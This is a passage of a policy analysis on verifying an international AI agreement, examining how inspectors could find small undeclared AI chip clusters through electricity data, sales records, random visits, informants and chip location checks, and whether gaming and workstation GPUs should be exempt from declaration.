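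An average raid found about 25 mining machines. These typically draw between 1.3 and 3.3 kilowatts each, so the total load was roughly 30 to 80 kilowatts, comparable to a cluster of 30 to 80 H100s. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor seized 71 machines from four premises after an operation lasting about a month, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

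Most sites probably ran for longer before anyone noticed. Tenaga Nasional put its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit, or about 330,000 ringgit per site. At a business tariff of around half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, a site drawing 30 to 80 kilowatts would take between one and two and a half years to use that much electricity. Two years without detection would be far too long under the MIRI draft, because 80 H100s could do enough training to break the draft's ban in under five months.

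China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining shows how much a search can miss. After the ban, the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network fell by about 70 percent. China's reported share of world mining dropped to zero in July and August, then returned to 22 percent in September, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The researchers doubt that miners could have rebuilt so much in a month. They think many had never stopped and that the location data for the summer was wrong. That data comes from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share the earnings. It also puts about 3 percent of world mining in Germany, where the researchers know of no significant mining.

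If the September figure is right, the mining machines still running in China made about 30 quintillion guesses per second. The most efficient models then available needed about 30 joules per trillion guesses, so together the machines drew at least 0.9 gigawatts, enough to power around 900,000 H100s. China still ranked third in the world four years after the ban, with 14 percent of mining, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025).

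The Cambridge researchers name small, scattered operations as one reason mining survived. Nobody knows what share of illegal miners any of the three governments found in its raids, because nobody has a full count.

### Why AI clusters would be harder to find

Malaysia's success depended on electricity theft. When someone bypasses a meter, the electricity company supplies more power than it bills for and can look for the difference. Most owners of small AI clusters pay their bills, so their electricity companies have no loss to trace.

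Owners of AI chips also have much less reason to steal electricity. A mining machine that costs a few thousand dollars can use more than $2,500 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 costs around $30,000 and uses about $900 of electricity a year, or 3 percent of its price. Cheap power therefore matters much more to miners, who gather where they can get it. A university or company can put its AI servers wherever its staff are.

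The Bitcoin network also provides a check that AI lacks. Anyone can estimate its total computing power from public data, and data from mining pools give a rough idea of where the machines are. This is how outsiders learned that China's ban had failed to end mining. AI clusters don't have to report to any network, so a government could miss a fifth of them without any statistic showing it.

Police who find a mining machine also know what it is for, whereas an AI server may look much like any other server and may be doing permitted work. The three governments were enforcing their own laws, motivated by power shortages or stolen electricity. Under an AI agreement, the government that controls the electricity records could be the one hiding chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that rough energy measurements may catch only large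 violations, and that smaller ones would need more precise monitoring.

### What site visits can add without a lead

Inspectors inside a building can settle questions that pictures and electricity records leave open. But challenge inspections start with a suspicion, and a small cluster will rarely show physical signs that raise one.

Inspectors could instead visit a random sample of known data centers. Pilz and Heim thought that about a fifth of the world's data centers were in China, which would be 2,000 to 6,000. If a country has 4,000 data centers and 100 of them contain undeclared AI clusters, about 120 random visits would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This is far more practical than sampling all the country's commercial buildings, though it would find only clusters in known data centers. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed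 18 inspections a year. At that rate 120 visits would take more than six years, so an AI agreement would need to allow many more inspections a year.

Visits to colocation centers would be particularly useful, since one building may contain the servers of dozens of small owners. At declared sites, inspectors could also compare the facility with its plans, a practice known in nuclear safeguards as design information verification. Baker and colleagues suggest using it to check that a declared data center has no additional rooms full of undeclared chips.

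Inspectors who visited ordinary offices and laboratories at random to look for the smallest clusters would almost always find none. An inspector could identify two servers in a back room within a few minutes, but would need a sales record or an informant to lead them to that room.

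## Can sales records, audits and informants reach many small holders?

Sales records can lead investigators to most of the small firms that bought AI servers new. Finding the current owners is harder, because nobody has to keep track of a server after its first sale. Audits and informants can catch some of what the records miss, but auditors need a list of sites to choose from, and informants have to know about the machines. Chips that report their own location would make resales easier to follow, but few chips already in use do this.

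### One server's paper trail

Suppose a medical-imaging company bought a server with eight H100s from a local dealer in 2024. Nvidia had sold the chips to a server builder, which sold the finished server to a distributor, which sold it to the dealer, a route much like the one Tavenner describes. In 2026 the company drops its AI project and sells the server to a second-hand broker, who sells it to someone else.

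| Holder | Records it would normally have | What they tell an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Serial numbers of the chips, name of the server builder | That the eight chips exist |
| Server builder | Which chips went into which server, name of the distributor | Which machine to look for |
| Distributor | Invoice to the dealer | Which dealer to ask |
| Dealer | Invoice and delivery address | The first user |
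| Medical-imaging company | Invoice, tax and insurance records, perhaps a receipt from the broker | That it sold the server, and perhaps to whom |
| Broker | Perhaps the next buyer's name | Perhaps the present owner |
| Second-hand buyer | Perhaps a receipt | Nothing, until someone finds the buyer |

The trail of sales records often ends when a company sells its chips to a broker. The company needs the original invoice for its tax return and any warranty claim, but it has little use for the broker's name once it has been paid. The broker may also take a server apart and sell the parts to different buyers.

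Investigators lose track of more servers with each sale. If they could trace 90 percent of servers through each sale, they would trace 66 percent to the first user, after four sales, and 53 percent to a second-hand buyer, after six. They could probably trace more than 90 percent through the early sales and less through the later ones.

A seller's record can also name the wrong owner from the start. The buyer may be a leasing company, a parent company that sent the server to a subsidiary abroad, or a front company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If that is true, TSMC's records could have been accurate about who placed the orders without identifying the real customer.

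Sellers can reduce this problem by checking their buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends software that searches corporate filings for hidden owners, but describes it as a screen before a sale, not a way to monitor the buyer afterwards. The checks also vary in quality. US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026).

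### A census from the makers' records

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing data-center chips, based on the makers' records and any registries that governments already have. Makers would hand over the serial numbers of the chips they had shipped, and investigators would cross off those that owners had declared. The makers' records would name the first buyer of each remaining chip, which gives investigators somewhere to start.

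Aarne and Petrie expect such a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily. A small number of multinational companies hold most of these chips in a limited number of large data centers, and export rules already require them to keep records. This supports high coverage of computing power, but it doesn't apply to small owners. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents (8-bit) by the end of 2026, a census that covered 95 percent would miss 2.5 million, and small owners would probably hold a disproportionate share of those.

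They concede that perfect coverage would be very difficult, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records. That risk depends on where the chipmaker is based. American inspectors could check China's Nvidia chips against Nvidia's books without China's help, but for Huawei chips they would need records from a Chinese company. Chinese inspectors in the United States would have a bigger problem, because most of the makers are American. TSMC's production records in Taiwan could help both sides check totals, though they wouldn't show who ended up with the chips.

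Governments could also require better records of new sales. In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have regulated chip exports by order size, with the lightest rules for orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. An order of that size could exceed 2,000 H100-equivalents (16-bit), more than a hundred times the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that even these small buyers would probably have had to show where their money came from, who ultimately owned them, and that they had been in business before October 2022. The government withdrew the draft rule in March.

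### Asking the owners

A legal duty to report is the cheapest check, and it would catch many holdings that a government had merely overlooked. But the owner of one or two servers may never hear about it. Governments could add a question about chips to a form that firms already complete, such as a tax return, and dealers could write to past customers. Owners who want to hide chips would not answer, but honest answers would still reduce the number of leads inspectors had to follow.

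Aarne and Petrie think the registration threshold for data-center chips could be fairly low, because a registry costs little to run and would make closer oversight easier later. They would add random visits to check that the registered owner still controls the chips and hasn't added them to a powerful unregistered cluster.

Car registers show how a government can track goods as they are resold. A seller reports the sale to avoid the next owner's fines, and the buyer registers because it is illegal to drive the car otherwise. Second-hand servers have no such registration requirement. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each exported chip should be, even after several resales. US congressman Bill Foster would go further. He plans a bill that would require a license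 to operate advanced GPUs and a check of the license before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. That would tie the record to the current operator, as a car register does.

### Sampling dealers and reading rental listings

Investigators can check a sample of sales instead of tracing every one. Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors of consumer GPUs to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. The same method would suit workstation cards and small servers, whose invoices usually name a business that investigators can telephone. Investigators should draw the sample from the maker's serial numbers, because a dealer who chose the invoices could leave out sales they wanted to hide.

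A larger sample can rule out smaller amounts of diversion. If 300 randomly chosen cards all turn out to have gone to ordinary buyers, investigators can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all cards went elsewhere. One percent of the 12.5 million graphics boards shipped in the second quarter of 2026 is 125,000. The same result from 3,000 cards would lower that limit to about 12,500. Sampling can rule out diversion on a very large scale, but not a single buyer with a few hundred cards. It also can't show what happened to a card after the customer took it home.

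Rental marketplaces have information about current holders. On Vast.ai, for example, owners rent out their machines, and customers can see each machine's GPU model, number of GPUs and country. An inspector could rent a machine for an hour to test whether its speed matches the description. An agreement could also require marketplaces to give inspectors the owners' names. EU rules already require many online platforms to report their sellers' earnings to tax authorities.

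Rental listings could be especially useful if, as Epoch AI suspects, newer cloud companies own most of the untraced computing power. But one machine may appear on several sites, or under the name of a firm that rents it from someone else. Universities and companies that use their own servers won't appear.

### What random visits would find

Suppose inspectors have a list of small sites where AI chips might be, compiled from sales records, rental listings and university directories. They visit 3 percent of them at random. Each undeclared site on the list has a 97 percent chance of escaping a visit, so for *k* undeclared sites the chance of visiting at least one is:

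1 − 0.97ᵏ

Aarne and Petrie use the same formula for testing new chips for tampering.

| Undeclared sites on the list | Chance of visiting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 50% |
| 100 | 95% |

A modest program could therefore detect widespread failure to declare, but it would probably miss a few isolated cases. It would require 240 visits a year for a list of 8,000 sites. If inspectors drew a new sample each year, the chance of visiting at least one of ten undeclared sites would rise from 26 percent in one year to 78 percent over five.

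The visits also help estimate how many sites are missing from the declaration. If 240 visits turned up three undeclared clusters, the best estimate for the whole list would be 100 undeclared clusters, but with so few finds the true number could be from about 20 to 290.

All of this applies only to sites on the list. If a country had 100 undeclared sites but the list included only 20 of them, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 95 to 46 percent. Inspectors have no chance of finding a site that isn't on the list, however many visits they make. They should therefore draw up the list themselves, or at least add to it from sources that the inspected government doesn't control.

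Auditors also need to arrive with little warning, since someone can move a couple of servers out of a building in an afternoon. The Chip Security Act, the American bill on locating exported chips, allows "periodic" audits as one way to comply. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the word doesn't require audits to be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

Cost is likely to keep inspection programs small. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but so labor-intensive that export authorities should save them for high-risk cases. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which would run them, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar mentions video tours as a cheaper alternative but warns that owners could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

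### Estimating the holders on neither list

Comparing two incomplete lists of holders can show roughly how many are on neither list, a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish there are by tagging one catch, releasing it and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. Statistical offices use a version of it to check a census. After the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau surveyed a sample of areas again and matched the people it found against the census records.

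Suppose dealers' records name 4,000 small holders and a separate survey finds 3,000, of whom 1,500 are also in the dealers' records. Half of the survey's holders appear on the dealers' list, so that list probably covers about half of all holders:

4,000 × 3,000 ÷ 1,500 = 8,000

The two lists together name 5,500 different holders, which leaves about 2,500 that are on neither. Because the lists are long, random error is small, and the 95 percent range for the total number of holders is about 7,800 to 8,200.

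That narrow range is misleading, because the method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a holder's chance of being on the other. This is unlikely for AI chips, since a company that buys openly from a large dealer is also easier to find in a survey. If holders on the dealers' list were twice as likely as others to appear in the survey, the same three numbers would imply 12,000 holders, or 16,000 if they were three times as likely. Holders who have taken care to stay out of all records have almost no chance of appearing on either list, so a verifier can learn very little about them from the estimate.

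Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If analysts missed one in five shared names because firms had bought through subsidiaries, they would count only 1,200 matches and estimate 10,000 holders.

The most serious problem arises when one government shapes both lists. If its officials kept the same awkward owners out of the dealers' records and the survey, the large overlap would wrongly suggest that the lists were nearly complete. With 2,500 matches instead of 1,500, the estimate would fall to 4,800, only 300 more than the two lists contain together. A verifier should insist on at least one list from outside the country, such as a foreign maker's shipping records. Even then, the result is better evidence of a large gap than of a small one.

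Statistical offices face a milder version of this problem with very small firms. In its economic census, the US Census Bureau sends forms to larger businesses and a sample of small ones, and relies on tax records for much of the rest. EU countries exempt firms with little cross-border trade from detailed monthly reports, then estimate the missing trade.

A chip declaration could work the same way, with a named list of larger holdings and an estimated total for smaller ones. Suppose a country has 600,000 firms of a kind that might own an AI server. If its statistical office questioned 6,000 of them at random and found servers at 30, it would estimate 3,000 owners nationwide, with a range of about 2,000 to 4,300. Foreign inspectors could repeat the survey on a new sample. But the estimate wouldn't identify the owners, and it would be too low if some of them lied.

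### Informants and challenge inspections

Informants can lead inspectors to sites that are not on any list. US export officials already get some of their leads from industry tips and from companies that confess their own violations, according to Tavenner. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

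Informants are much more useful against a network of small clusters than against a single small holding. MIRI argues that training a model in secret on small scattered clusters would take tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. If 200 technicians maintained such a network and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year is 87 percent. If only three people know about a server in a company's back room, the same calculation gives 3 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government running its own secret network would pick people it trusted and could threaten their families. MIRI's conclusion that nobody could guarantee every technician's silence is still reasonable for a large network.

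Rewards for informants would have to suit small cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, but an undeclared server might bring no penalty, so a fixed payment would work better. BSA, a software industry group, has long paid people who report businesses using unlicensed software, and many of those businesses are small. Rewards also attract mistaken and malicious reports, and a paid tip about a holding that an owner forgot to declare would waste an inspection. An amnesty during the first months would give such owners time to correct the record.

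A good tip may lead to a challenge inspection. MIRI's plan would let the United States and China inspect a specific site on suspicion or choose sites at random. One discovery could lead to others if the machines showed signs of being part of a larger network.

Governments may hesitate to use this right for small holdings. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed its members to demand challenge inspections since 1997, but no member did so in the first 25 years. Accusing a rival government is a serious diplomatic step, and few leaders would take it over twenty H100s. Investigators already concentrate on larger cases. Tavenner describes the aim of US export enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings. Routine random visits involve no accusation, so they are a better tool for small sites.

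### Chips that report their location

The most promising way to follow a chip after resale is to have it report its location. In the leading method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometers away. With several servers, a verifier could often establish which country a chip is in, but not which building it is in or who owns it.

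CSET compared this with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar, though the researchers still recommend them for following up leads. The researchers also warn that location checks have significant shortcomings that policymakers have mostly overlooked.

The servers needed for location verification would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that existing chips would need only a firmware update, a change to their built-in software. The chip industry's trade association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Foster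 says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

No US law yet requires such checks. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three chip-export measures to the annual defense bill, but as of early December it was unclear whether the Chip Security Act was one of them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The version Huizenga proposed in June (2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security measures on exported chips. It would cover only chips designed or marketed for AI data centers, and none in the United States. Under it, the department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, but wouldn't have to. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because a future treaty could use it.

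Although the law does not yet require it, Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would make AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery.

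Even so, 100,000 is less than 2 percent of the 7 million H100-generation and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by October 2025. The new requirement applies to cloud companies, so it won't cover a hospital or a university department that runs its own server. The bill would apply to exports and transfers made after its rules take effect. A second-hand sale in Malaysia might count as a transfer, but one in Texas wouldn't.

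A firmware update could in principle bring older chips into the system, but someone has to install it, and the chip has to be connected to a network when the server contacts it. Some chips may also be too old to have the necessary security features. The medical-imaging company's H100s are probably new enough, since engineers have demonstrated the method on that model. But Nvidia would have to send the update to whoever bought them from the broker, and it doesn't have the buyer's name.

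## Should gaming and workstation cards be left out of the count?

A declaration can sensibly leave out the gaming cards in people's homes, because checking them would be intrusive and each one adds very little computing power. It should still count a warehouse full of the same cards. Exempting small amounts of computing power is therefore better than exempting a type of product. Workstation cards are the hardest to classify, because engineers and film studios buy them one or two at a time, but some have more memory than an H100.

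### Why people's own cards are usually left alone

Early work on governing AI through chips, published in 2024, recommended focusing on the chips in AI supercomputers and leaving out consumer hardware as far as possible, partly to protect privacy. People do so much of their private lives on computers that any record of their computing could expose them. A list of who owns which card would reveal less than monitoring what people run, but nobody can check that it is complete without looking inside homes.

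The number of cards is also discouraging. If 128 to 300 million graphics boards are in use, and 1 to 5 percent of them are about as fast as an RTX 4090, a registry of only the fastest gaming cards would have 1.3 to 15 million entries. Visiting one owner in a thousand would mean 1,300 to 15,000 home visits. On nearly all of them, inspectors would find one card, equivalent to a third of an H100, in a PC used for games.

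Aarne and Petrie think consumer GPUs can probably be exempt if governments stop any one buyer from stockpiling them and make reasonable efforts to limit their usefulness for large-scale computing. They expect intelligence agencies and data-center inspections to quickly detect large-scale use of consumer cards by a state or major company, and they think a buyer would be easier to spot the more of the supply it took.

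Sales figures give this last argument some support. At the mid-2026 rate, suppliers ship about 50 million boards a year. If 1 to 5 percent of those were top cards, or 0.5 to 2.5 million, a buyer of 100,000 would take 4 to 20 percent of a year's supply. Distributors would probably notice that, and sampling their sales could confirm it. They would be much less likely to notice a purchase of 1,000 cards.

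A large stockpile of gaming cards would also be easier to see than H100s with the same total computing power. Three RTX 4090s match one H100's speed but draw almost twice the power, since Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 watts and the H100 at 700. If the rest of each machine adds power in proportion, a 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellite searches reliably find, would hold about 10,000 H100s but only enough gaming cards to match about 5,000.

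Aarne and Petrie argue, less convincingly, that restricting new consumer GPUs would do little to stop malicious actors because nobody could recall those already sold. That is true for the first year or two. But if owners replace their boards every four to six years, a rule on new sales would reach about half the stock within two or three years, including the fastest cards. The difficulty of recalling cards is also not a reason to leave large groups of them out of the count.

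Aarne and Petrie expect little harm from malicious actors running or fine-tuning models on consumer cards, because their scheme would keep the most powerful models on protected chips, where outsiders would be unlikely to obtain them. But developers have already published the parameters of many large models, and no agreement could undo that. A few dozen gaming cards are enough for the kind of further training that the MIRI draft would ban.

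### Why the product type is a poor guide

Gaming cards, workstation cards and data-center cards can contain the same chip. Nvidia used one design, called AD102, in the RTX 4090, in the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card and in the L40S for servers. The differences lie in memory, cooling, software support and price. On price, gaming cards come out well ahead:

| Product | Memory | H100-equivalents (16-bit) | Price at launch | Price per H100-equivalent |
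|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, gaming (2022) | 24 GB | 0.33 | $1,599 | $4,800 |
| RTX 5090, gaming (2025) | 32 GB | 0.42 | $1,999 | $4,700 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation (2025) | 96 GB | 0.51 | About $8,500 | $17,000 |
| DGX Spark, desktop AI machine (2025) | 128 GB, shared with the main processor | 0.13 | $3,999 | $32,000 |
| H100, data center (2022) | 80 GB | 1 | About $30,000 | $30,000 |

Shops have often charged well above the launch price for the gaming cards, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Workstation cards offer less speed for the money, but they can hold larger models. The DGX Spark is slow, and its buyers pay mainly for its memory.

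A limit written with H100s in mind can be reached for much less money with gaming cards. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Its page *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* puts the cost of nine at $270,000 or more, so the limit would affect few private owners. Nineteen RTX 5090s have the same speed as eight H100s and cost $38,000 at the launch price. That is still beyond the budget of nearly all gamers, but within reach of a small business or a wealthy hobbyist.

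A drafter of MIRI's treaty has said that the difference between an H100 and a top consumer card is probably less than tenfold. The drafter expected the technical body to classify desktop GPUs marketed for AI as AI chips. The drafter also thought banning the very best consumer cards would be tolerable, but banning ordinary laptops would be very costly or impossible.

Buyers cut off from data-center chips have already turned to gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024), by Erich Grunewald for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is the fullest study. It cites news reports that Chinese workshops were refitting gaming cards for AI work, by upgrading the memory or reshaping the card to fit a server, and that Chinese resellers were stockpiling them. It concludes that Chinese users were probably running small and medium-sized AI jobs on such cards.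 By 2025 sellers were offering RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice what Nvidia had installed. An inspector who took the memory figure for one of these cards from Nvidia's website would record half the true amount.

The interest extends to discarded hardware. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) describes tests of whether the CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia sold for mining cryptocurrency, could still do AI work. The stated aim was to relieve shortages that US export controls had caused in places such as mainland China. Hundreds of thousands of mining cards were becoming obsolete. A rule written for "gaming cards" or "data-center chips" would not clearly cover them.

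Still, buyers who could get data-center chips evidently preferred them to gaming cards, even at smugglers' prices. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which equals the rated speed of about 2 million RTX 4090s. Restricted Nvidia chips were still arriving in September 2026, partly through purchases by universities, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade.

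Buyers' preference for data-center chips may not last under an agreement that exempts gaming cards. If every data-center chip had to be declared and monitored, the exemption would make gaming cards more attractive. The evidence of how buyers behave comes from a market in which neither kind is counted, so it probably understates the demand for gaming cards that an exemption would create.

### What a stockpiler could collect

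IAPS simulated how many high-end consumer GPUs Chinese buyers could acquire up to 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible.

| Scenario | How the buyers get cards | IAPS's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke tighter US controls | Likely, if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly work and policy on consumer cards changes little |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad access to the market | Implausible, because the US would react, so useful as an upper bound |
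| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, with illicit trade making up part of the difference | What better policy could achieve |

A well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and better rules and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS judges that such a stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and within five years could match the computation that was then expected for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the leading developers, and would probably amount to a fifth or less of the computing power from China's own AI chips.

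The first of these conclusions is easy to check. A hundred thousand RTX 4090s in one place, running at 30 percent of their rated 16-bit speed (the optimistic figure used in the earlier example of pooled cards), would perform about 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, they would take about 25 days to perform the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4. IAPS lists practical obstacles, including driver software, the cards' shape and a license that forbids using many of them in data centers, but thinks that a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

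The stockpile would fall behind the frontier, which is reassuring for export controls because they aim to preserve a lead. That matters less under an agreement with a fixed limit, such as the MIRI draft, because the same 100,000 cards would take 28 hours to exceed its limit of 10²⁴ operations.

A stockpile of that size would draw at least 45 megawatts, so searchers would have a good chance of finding it. Far smaller holdings would be harder to find. About 350 gaming cards could reach 10²⁴ operations in a year at the efficiency Pluralis achieved in its public run, and in one building they would draw less power than many supermarkets. Under MIRI's definition, these cards amount to roughly 117 H100-equivalents, well over the threshold, and an owner who did not register them would be in violation. If an agreement exempted gaming cards as a class, the owner would not have to register them, and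 an inspector who found them would have no reason to record them.

### What newer cards and methods change

IAPS expected data-center GPUs to be about three times faster than consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025, and about five times faster by 2035. The gap in rated speed has already reached the 2035 figure. The RTX 4090 was a third as fast as the H100, the data-center chip of its day, while the RTX 5090 is less than a fifth as fast as the newer B200. Rated speed differs from actual training speed, but the trend matches the forecast. Gaming cards matter less each year to anyone competing with the leading companies.

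Gaming and workstation cards matter more to anyone who only needs to cross a fixed limit. The RTX 5090 is about a quarter faster than the RTX 4090 and has a third more memory, and scattered owners can now pool such cards over the internet. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests that a memory limit on unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with pooled training. If it weren't, governments could lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins, but tracking chips would then become harder and more intrusive, and owners of consumer cards would feel the intrusion first.

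There has been little research on what checks would apply to gaming and workstation cards. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 taxonomy leaves out consumer GPUs and CPUs (general-purpose processors). They find that monitoring known chips would remain workable at small scales, but partly because the taxonomy excludes chips without built-in security features. They also expect progress in hardware and in low-bandwidth training to let a given amount of computation run on consumer GPUs. The omitted hardware could therefore become more important just as the limits an agreement needs become stricter.

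### How US export rules drew the line

Since 2022, the United States has revised which consumer cards fall under its export limits. The first limits, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at very high speed. Gaming cards lacked such links, so the limits did not cover the RTX 4090, which went on sale that month.

A year later the Commerce Department replaced the condition about links with a limit of 4,800 TPP, which took effect on November 17, 2023, as Jarred Walton explained in *Maximum PC*. The RTX 4090, at about 5,300 TPP, was now over the limit, and PC Gamer reported the news in *No more Nvidia RTX 4090 GPUs for China*.

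The rules also test performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. This test stops makers from selling many small chips in place of one large one, but it applies only to products designed or marketed for data centers. The RTX 4080, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8, which is above the limit of 5.92 for a chip of that speed. It would need a license for China if Nvidia sold it as a data-center card, but it doesn't need one as a gaming card.

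According to IAPS, exporters of gaming cards above 4,800 TPP can use a special exception for products not designed or marketed for data centers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to allow it. Chinese buyers therefore had partial legal access to the top cards.

Nvidia responded by making slower versions for China. The RTX 4090 D, from December 2023, has fewer working cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Even specialist reporters struggled to follow its status. TweakTown's *US government is adjusting export regulations for China* called the card banned in its headline but wrote below that it "could be axed". The RTX 5090 D followed in January 2025 with a TPP of about 4,750, nearly 30 percent below the ordinary RTX 5090, though it was almost as fast in games. This is useful to negotiators because it shows that a maker can reduce a card's AI speed without spoiling it for gamers.

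A purely technical limit can also catch products it wasn't meant to cover. CSET's *A Growing Yard* found that three Tachyum CPUs might need a full license for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server CPUs also fell within the controls, although they seemed to qualify for the exception. IAPS recommended keeping the distinction between data-center and consumer products for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't work around.

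On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department eased licensing for sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says this and a push in Congress to restrict remote access to chips sent mixed signals about American aims. Neither paper describes a change for gaming cards, so the 2023 limit still seems to apply to them. A Chinese company may therefore be able to license an H200 more easily than a shop can import an RTX 4090, even though the H200 has about three times the TPP.

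Versions of the Chip Security Act differ on whether they cover gaming cards. Senator Tom Cotton's bill covered chips by their export classification, according to CSIS, and the fastest gaming cards, including the RTX 4090, fall within that classification. Huizenga's June 2026 version covers only chips designed or marketed for AI data centers, which would leave those cards out.

Export officials can accept a test based on marketing because they assess a product as it leaves the maker, when its intended market is fairly clear. A declaration covers chips that have been in use for years. By then the maker's intention matters much less than whether the card is in someone's home or in a rack with 500 others.

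### Chips that work only in small groups

Limiting the connections between chips might make the exemption safer. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the "fixed set" as a way for chips to qualify for exemption from US export controls. The maker or a regulator would approve a small group of chips, for example the eight in one server. Those chips could exchange data with each other at full speed, but only very slowly with chips outside the group. The owner could run a model on the server but could not combine a thousand servers into a cluster for training. For gaming cards, the approved group could be a single card, since games don't benefit from large numbers of GPUs.

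Fixed sets don't exist on current hardware, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and makers can't add them to chips already sold unless the chips have suitable firmware. The idea still appears in proposals. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists the sale of chips in fixed sets among the features that could qualify a chip for easier export terms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a related idea, "verifiable cluster configuration", which would let an outsider check the links between chips.

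Rahman thinks fixed sets would block the communication that decentralized training needs, but whether they do depends on how slow the outside connection is. A limit of several gigabits per second would prevent ordinary cluster training. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were trained over internet connections, however, so the limit would have to be far lower to stop runs like those. The best limit is an open research question.

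Gaming cards get their data from the PC's main processor and can't easily distinguish data from the PC's own disk from data sent by another machine. So a limit on data transfer strict enough to prevent pooling might also slow down games and video editing.

In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, to keep miners from buying up the supply. By May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed. A government-backed limit might be better protected, but the owners of millions of cards would have plenty of time and opportunity to try to get around it.

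Most researchers would put such controls on data-center chips instead. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommended on-chip controls mainly for those chips. Aarne and Petrie consider most of these mechanisms poorly suited to consumer hardware and suggest something milder, such as a small tax on cards with fast networking or on chips that can run any software. They point to games consoles, which run games well but make it difficult to run other programs. This approach would be cheap and would respect privacy, but it would affect only future sales.

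### Forty cards in one office

Suppose an animation studio has forty artists in one building, each with a workstation containing an Nvidia RTX 5000 Ada, a professional card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The studio's total is:

40 × 32 = 1,280 gigabytes

That is exactly the memory limit that MIRI added to its draft in April 2026. A cluster is covered only if it exceeds the limit, so the studio is exempt, but adding a card for one more artist would put it over. Its forty cards are about as fast as 10.5 H100s at 16 bits, well below the other limit of 16 H100s.

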